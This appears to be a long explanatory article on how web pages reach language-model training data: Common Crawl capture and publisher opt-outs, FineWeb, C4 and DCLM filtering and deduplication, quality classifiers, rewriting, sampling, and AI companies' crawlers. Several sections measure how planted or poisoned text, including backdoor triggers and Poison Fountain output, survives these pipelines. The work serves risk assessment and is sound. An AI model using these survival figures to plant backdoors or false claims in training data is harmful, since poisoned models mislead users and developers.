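If a script loads the article after the page opens, the capture exists and looks normal in the index but lacks the article.

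Common Crawl also truncates very large files. According to a correction attached to Burns's announcement, the limit was 1 MiB before the March 2025 crawl and has been 5 MiB since. Few pages come near either limit. Common Crawl reports that its June 2026 crawl held 354.59 TiB of uncompressed content, an average of about 180 KiB per page. Any corpus built from crawls before March 2025 may still be missing the ends of documents longer than 1 MiB.

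### How to check a page

In June 2026, Common Crawl published *The AI Visibility Audit*, a guide to checking whether a site is in its archive. Burns wrote it for search marketers and says the audit takes about 90 minutes with free tools. Youngblood's *How to Run an AI Visibility Audit* lists the five checks: CCBot's access to the site, the site's coverage in the index, its harmonic centrality, its structured data, and whether the server sends the full text without relying on scripts. Structured data, which is labelling that helps machines interpret a page, has no obvious bearing on whether CCBot stores the page.

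Anyone, including an auditor with no connection to the site, can check a page like this:

1. Look up the address in the public URL index for a particular crawl, then look up the whole domain, in case CCBot stored the page under a slightly different address. Check that the record holds a page. The July 2026 crawl has three records from bbc.com, but CCBot had only read the BBC's refusal and left.
2. Read the robots.txt file that Common Crawl stored during the same crawl, both with and without "www." in front of the domain. Files from earlier crawls show when a block began.
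3. Retrieve the stored copy and compare its text with the live page, with scripts turned off. For the homepage of suganthan.com, the small site from the previous section, the stored copy held 11,885 characters, all the text in the live HTML.
4. Request the live page under CCBot's name and again as an ordinary browser. If only the browser gets the page, a CDN or firewall is probably blocking the crawler. The result isn't conclusive, because some firewalls also look at the network a request comes from. Common Crawl publishes CCBot's network addresses, so the site's owner can also look for genuine visits in the server's logs.

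Each cause leaves a different trace:

| Cause | What the checks show |
|---|---|
| CDN or firewall block | Refusals in the archive, or a different answer to CCBot's name than to a browser |
| robots.txt | A stored file that disallows CCBot, and no page captures after that date |
| Missing page or server fault | An error code in the archive, or no record |
| Text loaded by a script | A capture without the main text |
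| Truncation | A capture that stops before the end |
| Common Crawl did not select the address | No record, and nothing wrong with the site |

The last case is common, so a page's absence from one monthly crawl shows only that Common Crawl did not store that address that month. The site may not have been blocked, and another crawl may have stored the page. Someone who checked one month at random for the suganthan.com article with the newsletter link would have missed it eleven times out of twelve.

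Absence from every crawl that a corpus used is much stronger evidence. FineWeb and DCLM have no other source, so if a page is in none of the crawls behind them, they did not get it from that address. The page's text can still reach a model, because other sites may quote it and AI laboratories also run their own crawlers. Burns's claim that "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model" is therefore too strong. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined a version of the FineWeb-Edu corpus that left out sites refusing CCBot or other AI crawlers, and found that it still contained passages from the New York Times that other sites had quoted.

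### Who still lets CCBot in

Many of the refusals are recent. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 websites and found a rise in restrictions aimed at AI crawlers. They graded each site's robots.txt rules for the crawlers of six organisations, including Common Crawl. Common Crawl describes "a wave of copycats" after the New York Times blocked AI crawlers.

If careful publishers block crawlers more often than careless ones do, the average quality of the archive should fall. The most direct evidence comes from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), which compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation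 sites.

For CCBot, the May 2025 figures were 48.3% and 3.1%, so reputable sites were about 15 times as likely to refuse it. That gap had opened quickly:

| Sites that refuse CCBot in robots.txt | September 2023 | January 2024 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news | 4.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| Misinformation | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The reputable sites were also generally more popular, but the researchers concluded that popularity alone did not explain the difference. News organisations in general also blocked AI crawlers more often than any other sector, at 47% in Thunderbit's 2026 count. By country, the rate ranged from 88% of German news sites to none of the Russian ones.

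Misinformation sites make up 17% of the 4,079 sites on the two lists. If every site supplied the same number of pages and CCBot obeyed the May 2025 rules, misinformation sites would supply 28% of the remaining pages. So the claim that opt-outs raise the share of less reputable text holds for news, at least on these assumptions.

Across the whole web, the effect is much smaller, because most pages are neither journalism nor misinformation, and most of their owners have not refused CCBot. Suppose, for illustration, that misinformation sites supplied one crawled page in 1,000, and that the sites now refusing CCBot supplied a tenth of all crawled pages. If 3.1% of the misinformation sites refused as well, misinformation's share of the crawl would rise from 0.100% to about 0.108%.

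Robots.txt may also overstate the gap between reputable and misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Servers refused ClaudeBot at 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, but they refused anthropic-ai at 18.0% and 10.2%, respectively. The researchers did not test CCBot this way or examine any training corpus, where quality filters would change the mix again. A better test would be to use the public index to count captures from the same 4,079 sites in each crawl since 2023.

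When a newspaper leaves the archive, the effect on data poisoning depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs about 250 documents to plant a backdoor still has to get that many into the corpus. One who wants to change what a model says about a disputed subject may benefit more, because the corpus then contains less reporting that contradicts the attacker's claims. This benefit would probably be greatest on subjects that only a few outlets cover. A newspaper that refuses CCBot also hinders attackers somewhat, because it keeps out anything they post in the comments beneath its articles.

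News publishers now want Common Crawl to delete the pages it has stored, as well as stop collecting new ones. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* reported that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl. Their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, wrote to Common Crawl demanding that it honour their requests to remove stored content. In June, another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing its members' protected content and delete what it already held (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

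Common Crawl keeps a public registry of opt-outs, and the News/Media Alliance's entry alone lists more than 900 news websites. The dispute is partly about whether removal works. Common Crawl had agreed to remove New York Times articles and material from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that both were still available. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading publishers and said nobody had claimed that removal was "instantaneous or complete". He declined to comment on the June letter.

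If Common Crawl did delete the articles, corpora built afterwards from its old crawls would lack years of professional reporting as well as new articles. Corpora that developers have already downloaded would still contain that reporting.

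## How corpus builders filter, deduplicate and sample the crawl

Once Common Crawl has stored a page, each corpus builder decides separately whether to keep it. Paris and colleagues name nine corpora made from Common Crawl, from C4 to the recent Nemotron-CC, and observe that the builders compete on filtering. Retention rates therefore differ between corpora, and a page that one builder discards may end up in another's data.

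FineWeb is the easiest corpus to follow, because its researchers tested the main steps by training small models on the results.

### One page on its way into FineWeb

Take an article about pruning apple trees that CCBot has captured from a small gardening site. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the steps that would decide its fate:

1. **Address.** The software compares the page's address with a blocklist, which in FineWeb's case is meant to keep out adult content.
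2. **Text.** A program called trafilatura extracts the article from the HTML and leaves out most menus and other boilerplate. Common Crawl's own extracted text would have been cheaper to use, but it kept too many menus, and models trained on it scored lower.
3. **Language.** A small classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65, so a Polish translation of the article would drop out here.
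4. **Form.** Rules from MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, look at features such as length, common words and repetition.
5. **Near-duplicates.** If several sites carry the same article, one randomly chosen copy stays.
6. **More form.** A second set of rules removes pages that consist largely of fragments, repeated lines or placeholder text.
7. **Personal data.** The software anonymises email addresses and public IP addresses. The article itself stays.

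Penedo and colleagues give the volume at three points, for 96 crawls together:

| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| After steps 1 to 4 | about 36 trillion |
| After step 5 | 20 trillion |
| After step 6 | 15 trillion |

They give no figure for the text they started with, but another experiment shows how much the first steps remove. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied filters separately to a random sample of DCLM-Pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens from all the crawls before 2023. A rule against repetition left 45.3% of the tokens, and a rule that requires common English words left 50.4%. The English filter removed the most, leaving 28.2%. It removes almost nothing from a publisher who writes in English, so a retention rate averaged over the whole crawl understates the rate for English pages.

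### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Two hundred million pages make 20 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare directly. FineWeb instead uses MinHash, which reduces each page to a short list of numbers. Pages that share more wording have more matching numbers.

Suppose one site publishes "The ferry to Arran leaves at nine every morning" and another publishes the same sentence with "ten" instead of "nine". Each sentence has eight pairs of neighbouring words. Six pairs appear in both, and there are ten different pairs in all, so the similarity is 6/10, or 0.6.

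A hash function gives each pair a number that looks random but never changes for that pair. The table shows invented numbers from three such functions.

| Word pair | Sentence | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry | both | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| ferry to | both | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| to Arran | both | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Arran leaves | both | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| leaves at | both | 1 | 6 | 10 |
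| every morning | both | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| at nine | "nine" only | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| nine every | "nine" only | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| at ten | "ten" only | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| ten every | "ten" only | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For each function, the software keeps only the lowest number in each sentence. The "nine" sentence gets 1, 1, 1 and the "ten" sentence gets 1, 2, 1, so two of the three numbers agree. For any one function, the numbers agree when the lowest of all ten falls on one of the six shared pairs, which happens with probability 0.6. With enough functions, the share of matching numbers is a good estimate of the similarity, so the software doesn't have to compare the texts themselves.

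FineWeb uses runs of five words instead of two, and 112 functions in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For pages with similarity *s*, the chance of that is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. The software then links the matches into clusters. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have little in common, and one randomly chosen page survives. Someone who puts the same page on 100 domains should therefore expect about one document per crawl.

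### Several crawls, several copies

CCBot revisits many pages, so a builder who merges crawls has to decide whether to remove copies across crawls. At first, Penedo and colleagues removed copies across all the crawls, starting with the newest and working backwards. This removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result did little better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

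To see what deduplicating across all crawls at once had done, Penedo and colleagues took a crawl from late 2013 and trained one model on the text that had survived and another on the text they had deleted. The deleted text produced the better model. The surviving text had more advertisements, keyword lists and broken formatting, presumably because decent pages stay online and appear in many crawls, while much of what appears only once is junk. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left the 20 trillion tokens in the table.

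If a corpus builder removes copies across crawls, an open publisher's page counts as one document however often CCBot captures it. FineWeb does not remove copies across crawls, so a page captured in ten crawls can appear in it ten times.

Other builders have deduplicated across crawls. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of French and English models whose English web text came from TxT360, a corpus with filters similar to FineWeb's. TxT360's makers deduplicated 99 crawls together, which removed 80% of the data and left 4.83 trillion tokens.

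### Rules that raise test scores

Many of the form rules go back to Google's C4. Its builders dropped lines that didn't end like a sentence, very short pages, pages with any word from a "bad words" list, and pages with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". They also removed repeated three-line passages. The finished corpus had 172 billion tokens, about a ninetieth the size of FineWeb.

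Penedo and colleagues noticed that models trained on C4 still beat theirs on some tests, so they tested C4's filtering rules one at a time. The rule about line endings helped most, but they left it out because it removed about 30% of the tokens. They kept the others, which together removed about 7%.

The FineWeb team then looked for its own rules by comparing the good and bad versions of the 2013 crawl on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length. They picked out 16 possible rules where the two versions differed clearly. The three that raised test scores most went into FineWeb, where they remove about 22% of the tokens. Removing 7% and then 22% from 20 trillion tokens leaves about 14.5 trillion, close to the final 15 trillion.

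The researchers trained more than 70 models for these comparisons and kept a step if it raised average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They would not have kept a rule that caught poisoned pages but left the scores unchanged.

RefinedWeb was built in much the same way in 2023 for the Falcon models. Its pipeline uses the same text extractor, a language classifier and rules inspired by MassiveText, but it removes exact repeated passages as well as near-duplicates.

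### Quality classifiers

Rules about form let through much dull or badly written text, so most newer corpora add a quality classifier. Builders usually train it to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the top-scoring share of the crawl, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-3, using a classifier trained to recognise text like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit.

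The choice of good examples decides what the classifier rewards:

- **DCLM-Baseline** first applies rules like RefinedWeb's, then removes duplicates, and uses a fast word-based classifier for the final cut. It has about 3.8 trillion tokens.
- **FineWeb-Edu** selects the educational part of FineWeb. Llama 3, Meta's language model, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level, and a smaller model learned to imitate the scores. Pages that score 3 or more stay, which leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.
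- ***GneissWeb* (2025)** adds a classifier of its own to DCLM's. Of its 200,000 good examples, 190,000 are textbook chapters, blog posts and stories that a language model wrote.
- **Dolma 3** sorts pages by topic and applies a different cut-off to each. Graf and colleagues describe the earlier steps as a blocklist, rules on length, symbols and repetition, and an English filter with the same 0.65 threshold as FineWeb's.

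These choices favour some subjects. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had more pages about education, history and culture than FineWeb, and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. A page about apple trees may be more or less likely to be kept than an equally well-written page about hotels.

### Pages that a model rewrites

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus includes pages that a language model has rephrased. The aim is to turn messy web text into clean prose, often in the style of an encyclopedia.

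Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on documents that had already passed every filter. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each document paragraph by paragraph. About two thirds of the planted claims survived, but cruder poison mostly did not.

The researchers also planted a trigger phrase paired with an answer to a harmful request. The harmful answer survived in 70.0% of the documents, but the trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%. A backdoor needs its trigger, so on these figures an attacker would need about 15 times as many documents if the developer trained only on rewritten text. Rewriting doesn't protect against the attack in this way if the corpus also keeps the original pages.

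### How much each pipeline keeps

The best recent figures come from *Anti-AI in the Wild* by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline pipelines and ran the same 1,904 raw captures from 2026 crawls through each. The table compares their results with those of Mohri and colleagues and Graf and colleagues. The last column is a rough estimate for English pages. For Zhang and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues, it is the rate divided by the English share of the sample (28.1% of pages and 28.2% of tokens, respectively). For Dolma 3, it is the rate without the language filter.

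| Pipeline | Tested on | Unit | Share kept | English pages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,904 raw captures | pages | 15.3% | 54% |
| FineWeb (Zhang and colleagues) | the same captures | pages | 8.7% | 31% |
| DCLM-Baseline (Zhang and colleagues) | the same captures | pages | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Dolma 3 (Graf and colleagues) | pages with planted comments | pages | 5.5% | 14% |
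| RefinedWeb rules (Mohri and colleagues) | sample of crawls before 2023 | tokens | 13% | 46% |
| DCLM-Baseline (Mohri and colleagues) | the same sample | tokens | 2.1% | 7% |

The FineWeb figure looks sound, because a count of documents in the released corpus gives nearly the same result. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls. If each crawl had about 2.39 billion pages, as the September 2025 crawl did, FineWeb kept about 9% of them.

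The rate for DCLM-Baseline is less certain, because its two rows differ tenfold. One row counts pages and the other tokens, and a long page adds many more tokens than a short one. The 0.2% also comes from only about four surviving pages, so another sample could easily have given half or double that. The rebuilt pipeline may also be stricter than the original, since it let through only 1.2% of documents taken from FineWeb. The released corpus contains 3.8 trillion of the pool's 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. The 2.1% may be slightly high, because a small random sample contains fewer duplicates for the software to remove.

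The other rows have similar problems. Their pipelines start from different crawls and extract text with different programs, and every page in the Dolma 3 test had a comment section. The ranking of the pipelines is more reliable than the exact percentages. A risk assessor could assume that an ordinary English page has a 10% to 50% chance of being kept by a pipeline that uses rules alone or a mild classifier, and a chance in the low single digits for a corpus as selective as DCLM-Baseline.

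FineWeb keeps 8.7% of the crawl's pages, and FineWeb-Edu, by coincidence, keeps 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens. Multiplying the two suggests that FineWeb-Edu contains a little under 1% of the crawl, but this estimate is rough because it combines a share of pages with a share of tokens.

### What the filters do and don't test

These steps check a page's language, the form of its text, and how closely it resembles text the builder likes. None checks the page's claims against another source or takes into account who wrote it and why, so an article that gives the wrong month for pruning apple trees would get the same result as a correct one.

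The classifier used for the Gaperon models is a partial exception. To train it, Godey and colleagues had a Llama model label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality, using six criteria that included factual reliability and the use of credible sources. But the Llama model judged each page from the page alone, and its single label combined accuracy with the other criteria. The small classifier trained on those labels reads only the first 512 tokens of each page. Of the pages that Llama had labelled low, it marked 5% as high.

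Classifiers meant to select good web pages can favour unwanted text. Godey and colleagues found that they gave very high scores to leaked test questions, which builders usually want to keep out because they inflate a model's results. Zhang and colleagues tested text from Poison Fountain, a public service that gives AI crawlers fluent pages with deliberate mistakes. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored it slightly higher on average than ordinary FineWeb text (1.21 against 1.14), and DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of it above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The text may have scored so well because most of it imitates technical documentation.

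*Winter Soldier* (2025) reports the opposite result. An NVIDIA quality classifier marked all its poisoned documents as low quality. The poison was designed to teach the model a behaviour without ever showing it, and the researchers did not try to make the text look natural. Classifiers therefore offer some protection against poison that reads like nonsense, but the evidence gives no reason to rely on them against fluent text.

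### Planted text in real pipelines

Two studies from 2026 measured how often planted text survives a complete pipeline. Zhang and colleagues tested the output of three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers: Poison Fountain and two tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Three researchers checked 158 Poison Fountain texts by hand and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or faulty reasoning, in 110 of them.

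| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| All raw captures, for comparison | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than the average capture did, but it is in English and most captures are not. Compared with rough rates for English pages only, it passed C4 about as often as ordinary pages (51% against 54%) and FineWeb less than half as often (13% against 31%). Most of the FineWeb rejections came from a single rule about form, which rejected genuine documentation even more often, so the lower pass rate does not mean that FineWeb's filters caught the errors.

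Poison Fountain's code did even better, passing the pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open programming model, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code from GitHub. That pipeline takes code from public repositories, so the result matters for someone who uploads software rather than someone who publishes web pages.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in Common Crawl. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as serving it, and found it at three. CCBot captured pages there 704 times in the six crawls from January to June 2026, yielding 564 distinct documents. Archived Nepenthes pages survived the three pipelines at rates of 3.0% to 6.1%, close to the rates for freshly generated pages. Pages from a blogger's home-made tarpit survived far more often, at 69.1% in FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6% in C4's.

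One planted page reached a released corpus. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb documents from two crawls that contained 36 of those captures. They found one page of meaningless text, with a time stamp that matched the capture to the second. That is 2.8% of the 36, close to the 3.0% that the rebuilt pipeline predicted. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that planted text can get through every step from crawl to corpus.

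Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of planted comments survived filtering. The form rules kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that remained. Deduplication removed nothing more, probably because each comment was on a different page. With the original comments left in place, 7.2% of the pages survived. The researchers did not consider the difference significant, so whether a planted comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it.

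An open publisher supplies the whole page, so neither the comment figure nor the tarpit figures apply directly. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the poisoned versions' survival rates were within 6.4 percentage points of those of their clean originals. Those attacks used film reviews, code and chat data, not web pages, but the results suggest that poisoning a text has little effect on whether it passes the filters. An ordinary page's retention rate is therefore a fair starting estimate for a poisoned page of the same kind.

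A more direct test would be to publish harmless, marked pages on new websites and look for them in the next release of an open corpus. Neither study did this, and neither could test the private pipelines of the large AI companies.

### From the finished corpus to the training run

A corpus often holds more text than a developer needs. Godey and colleagues trained their models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, while FineWeb has 15 trillion. If a developer samples evenly from a corpus, the expected number of times the model reads any one document is

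expected readings = training tokens × share of the mix ÷ tokens in the corpus

Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 trillion tokens and takes 60% of them, 1.2 trillion, from FineWeb. The training run then uses each FineWeb document 0.08 times on average, so a given document has roughly an 8% chance of inclusion. If the developer takes the same 1.2 trillion tokens from the much smaller FineWeb-Edu, the run uses each document 0.92 times on average.

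The stricter filter makes no difference for the average FineWeb document. It has an 8.7% chance of getting into FineWeb-Edu, and 8.7% of 0.92 is 0.08 again. A strict filter leaves the amount of web text the same but takes it from fewer pages. The retention rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the final count of poisoned pages, which depends on whether they pass the filter more or less often than other pages. DCLM-Baseline's pipeline let through only 0.1% of Poison Fountain text, but it also let through only 0.2% of ordinary captures.

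Developers rarely sample evenly. Godey and colleagues raised the share of their better sources as training went on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a finer method, in which a classifier sorts pages into quality tiers, each with its own weight. Under this method, a page that scores well is more likely to stay in the corpus and also counts for more in training.

Some corpus builders also repeat pages after deduplication. TxT360's makers proposed a method they call rehydration, which restores some of the pages lost in deduplication by repeating each remaining page in proportion to the number of copies it had. Godey and colleagues adopted the method. It gives more weight to pages that CCBot captures many times or that many sites copy, and almost no extra weight to a new site with a few captures.

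Text is repeated more often in training when a language has little of it. In an experiment in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a small model was trained on most of its text no more than twice. But when the researchers kept only the best 20% of the Arabic pages, they had to repeat them five times to fill the training run, and when they kept only the best 10%, ten times. The model would therefore have been trained up to ten times on a poisoned Arabic page that passed the filter.

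Future corpus builders may filter less. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of unfiltered crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave the best results after many passes over the data. They estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool could beat a RefinedWeb-style selection if training used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By their formula for training compute, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations to read the pool once, so 10³⁰ operations would allow about 700 passes. In the near term, looser filters seem more likely than none at all.

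Mohri and colleagues base their case on average performance, which a few hundred planted documents would hardly change. They accept that harmful data could exist, for example false text that looks just like good text, but they found no large amounts of it in Common Crawl. That finding is reassuring about the web as a whole, but we can learn little about poisoning from it.

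## Crawlers run by the AI laboratories as a second way in

A page that Common Crawl never stores can still reach a language model, because several AI companies run their own crawlers. A site's owner can see these crawlers' visits in the server logs, but the companies have no public archive where anyone can check what they kept.

### Which crawlers collect training data

Most of the companies use different crawlers for different jobs. The table sorts the main ones by the purposes their operators declare.

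| Company | May collect training data | Serves search | Fetches pages at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| Amazon | Amazonbot | Amzn-SearchBot | Amzn-User |
| ByteDance | Bytespider | Bytespider | – |
| Google | Googlebot and other Google crawlers | Googlebot | several fetchers |

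OpenAI lets a site block GPTBot, its training crawler, and still admit OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. The site then stays in ChatGPT's search results but out of training. If the site admits both, OpenAI may crawl a page once and use the result for both purposes, so the page may be used for training even if the site's log shows only OAI-SearchBot.

Anthropic describes a similar split. A site that blocks ClaudeBot signals that Anthropic should leave its future material out of training, but the signal does not cover pages ClaudeBot has already collected. Meta says it uses Meta-ExternalAgent both to train AI models and to index content for its products, so a visit could serve either purpose. Amazon uses Amazonbot to improve its products and says it may also use the data for training, but a site owner can keep a page out of training by marking it "noarchive".

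Bytespider is the web crawler of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot. It collected pages for ByteDance's search engine years before the chatbot boom. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, it now collects them for search, recommendations and model training under that one name.

Google-Extended, often listed with these crawlers, is a name that a site owner can put in robots.txt. Google's existing crawlers do the fetching, so Google-Extended has no user-agent string, the label a crawler sends with each request. A site that disallows it tells Google not to train future Gemini models on its content. This also stops Google from supplying the content to Gemini's apps when they answer questions, but does not affect Google Search, as Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains. The owner sees Googlebot in the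 logs either way and cannot tell which use a visit served.

A shared setting may eventually replace these names. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans to honour a single robots.txt entry that refuses AI training by every participating company. An Anthropic employee drafted the entry, and Anthropic has begun to honour it. The others expect to follow over the next few months or in 2027. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that the entry governs only how a company uses content. Crawlers may still fetch the pages, and the entry doesn't affect text collected earlier.

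### Why a quoted page need not have been in the training data

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its answers, but retrieval does not. When a user asks about something recent, the chatbot's software can search an index or fetch a page, then add the text to the model's input.

If a museum posts new opening hours on Monday and a chatbot whose training ended months earlier quotes them on Tuesday, the page must have reached the model through retrieval. Whether a chatbot cites a page is therefore poor evidence of whether the page was in its training data. Retrieving a false page can still make the chatbot's answer wrong, but it can't plant a backdoor that stays in the model after the conversation ends.

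For some sites, most visits from AI companies are for retrieval. *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) counted daily visits in Search Engine Journal's server logs. The training crawlers GPTBot and ClaudeBot made 790 and 2,000 visits respectively, while ChatGPT-User made 11,100 and Claude-User 5,100, both to retrieve pages for users. Counting all "AI bots" there as training crawlers would greatly overstate how often the site is crawled for training. The site covers search marketing, a subject people probably ask chatbots about unusually often, so other sites may see a different balance.

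Retrieved text can also end up in training data. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* points out that a company that trains on its users' conversations may train on web pages quoted in them. The paper also notes that site owners cannot check the companies' claims that text collected by search crawlers isn't used for training.

### How much the crawlers fetch

Cloudflare publishes traffic statistics from its network in a service called Radar, and TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) tabulates each crawler's share of AI-crawler requests. The last column instead shows the share of pages in a Cloudflare sample that each crawler reached in October and November 2025, as Search Engine Journal reported it. A dash means the article gave no figure.

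| Crawler | Share of requests, Q3 2025 | Share of requests, Q3 2026 | Pages reached, October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 41.9% | 23.8% | 11.6% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 8.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 10.3% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| GPTBot | 12.2% | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 11.9% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Amazonbot | 6.7% | 7.0% | – |
| Bytespider | 3.0% | 4.1% | – |

The pages-reached column is the closest public equivalent to a capture rate for the laboratories' crawlers. In two months, GPTBot reached about one page in 28, and ClaudeBot and Meta-ExternalAgent each reached about one in 42. Each would presumably reach more over a longer period, but an ordinary page is far from certain to get a visit in any given month. The sample covers only sites on Cloudflare's network and gives no separate figures for new ones.

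Request shares are less informative because they count repeat visits and failures. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which also uses Radar data, found that 38.1% of crawler requests in September 2026 received an error in the 400 range, which includes "forbidden" and "not found". The shares can also change quickly. Bytespider made 14.1% of AI and search crawler requests in July 2024 and 2.4% a year later, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. Its share rose to 7.9% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell again.

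Results also depend on which network is measured. DataDome, which sells bot protection, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026. Meta-ExternalAgent and Meta-WebIndexer made 49.7% of them (Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026)). Meta's share is much smaller in Cloudflare's Radar figures, partly because they include Googlebot, and the two companies' customers probably differ as well.

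Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-purpose crawlers made over 36% of the requests. SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026) calculates from Cloudflare Radar data that training's share had fallen to 43.6% by October. Cloudflare sorts crawlers by the purpose their operators declare, so these figures would not show whether an operator trains on pages it said it was collecting for search.

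### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and their co-authors set up two new websites whose robots.txt files disallowed all AI crawlers, and linked to them from pages they controlled, such as personal websites. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, Amazonbot, Applebot and CCBot. Bytespider downloaded the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, although it had obeyed the rules when the researchers asked ChatGPT to visit.

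Kim and five colleagues (2025) used server logs to follow 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while varying the robots.txt rules on their institution's sites. Bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

ByteDance says that its crawler, Bytespider, obeys robots.txt, but the evidence conflicts. PPC Land reports that TollBit, which monitors crawlers for publishers, found that in the first half of 2026 Bytespider reached forbidden pages on close to half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. But *What is Bytespider?*, by the bot-tracking company Known Agents, puts the crawler's compliance at 95.7% in November 2026.

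Both could be right if TollBit counts sites with any violation and Known Agents counts individual visits. Suppose each visit has a 4.3% chance of breaking the rules, independently of the others. After 16 visits to each site, Bytespider would have broken the rules at least once at about half the sites (1 − 0.957¹⁶ ≈ 0.5). Both counts may also include impostors, since any program can call itself Bytespider. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement protocol, makes the same point about GPTBot. Site owners can check a visitor's network address against the lists OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but Bytespider often visits from addresses outside ByteDance's published ranges.

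Fetchers that act for a user are a separate case. OpenAI and Amazon say that robots.txt may not apply to theirs, and Meta says its own may bypass the file. Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI's documentation included ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt controls (PPC Land).

Silvers (2026) built a website for a made-up company to attract bots, and reported its traffic in *Feeding the Crawlers*. He attributed 248 million requests over five months to Alibaba's Qwen, more than to any other crawler. These requests were labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser and falsely listed a Google search as the referring page. Surveys that count crawlers by their declared names would miss this traffic.

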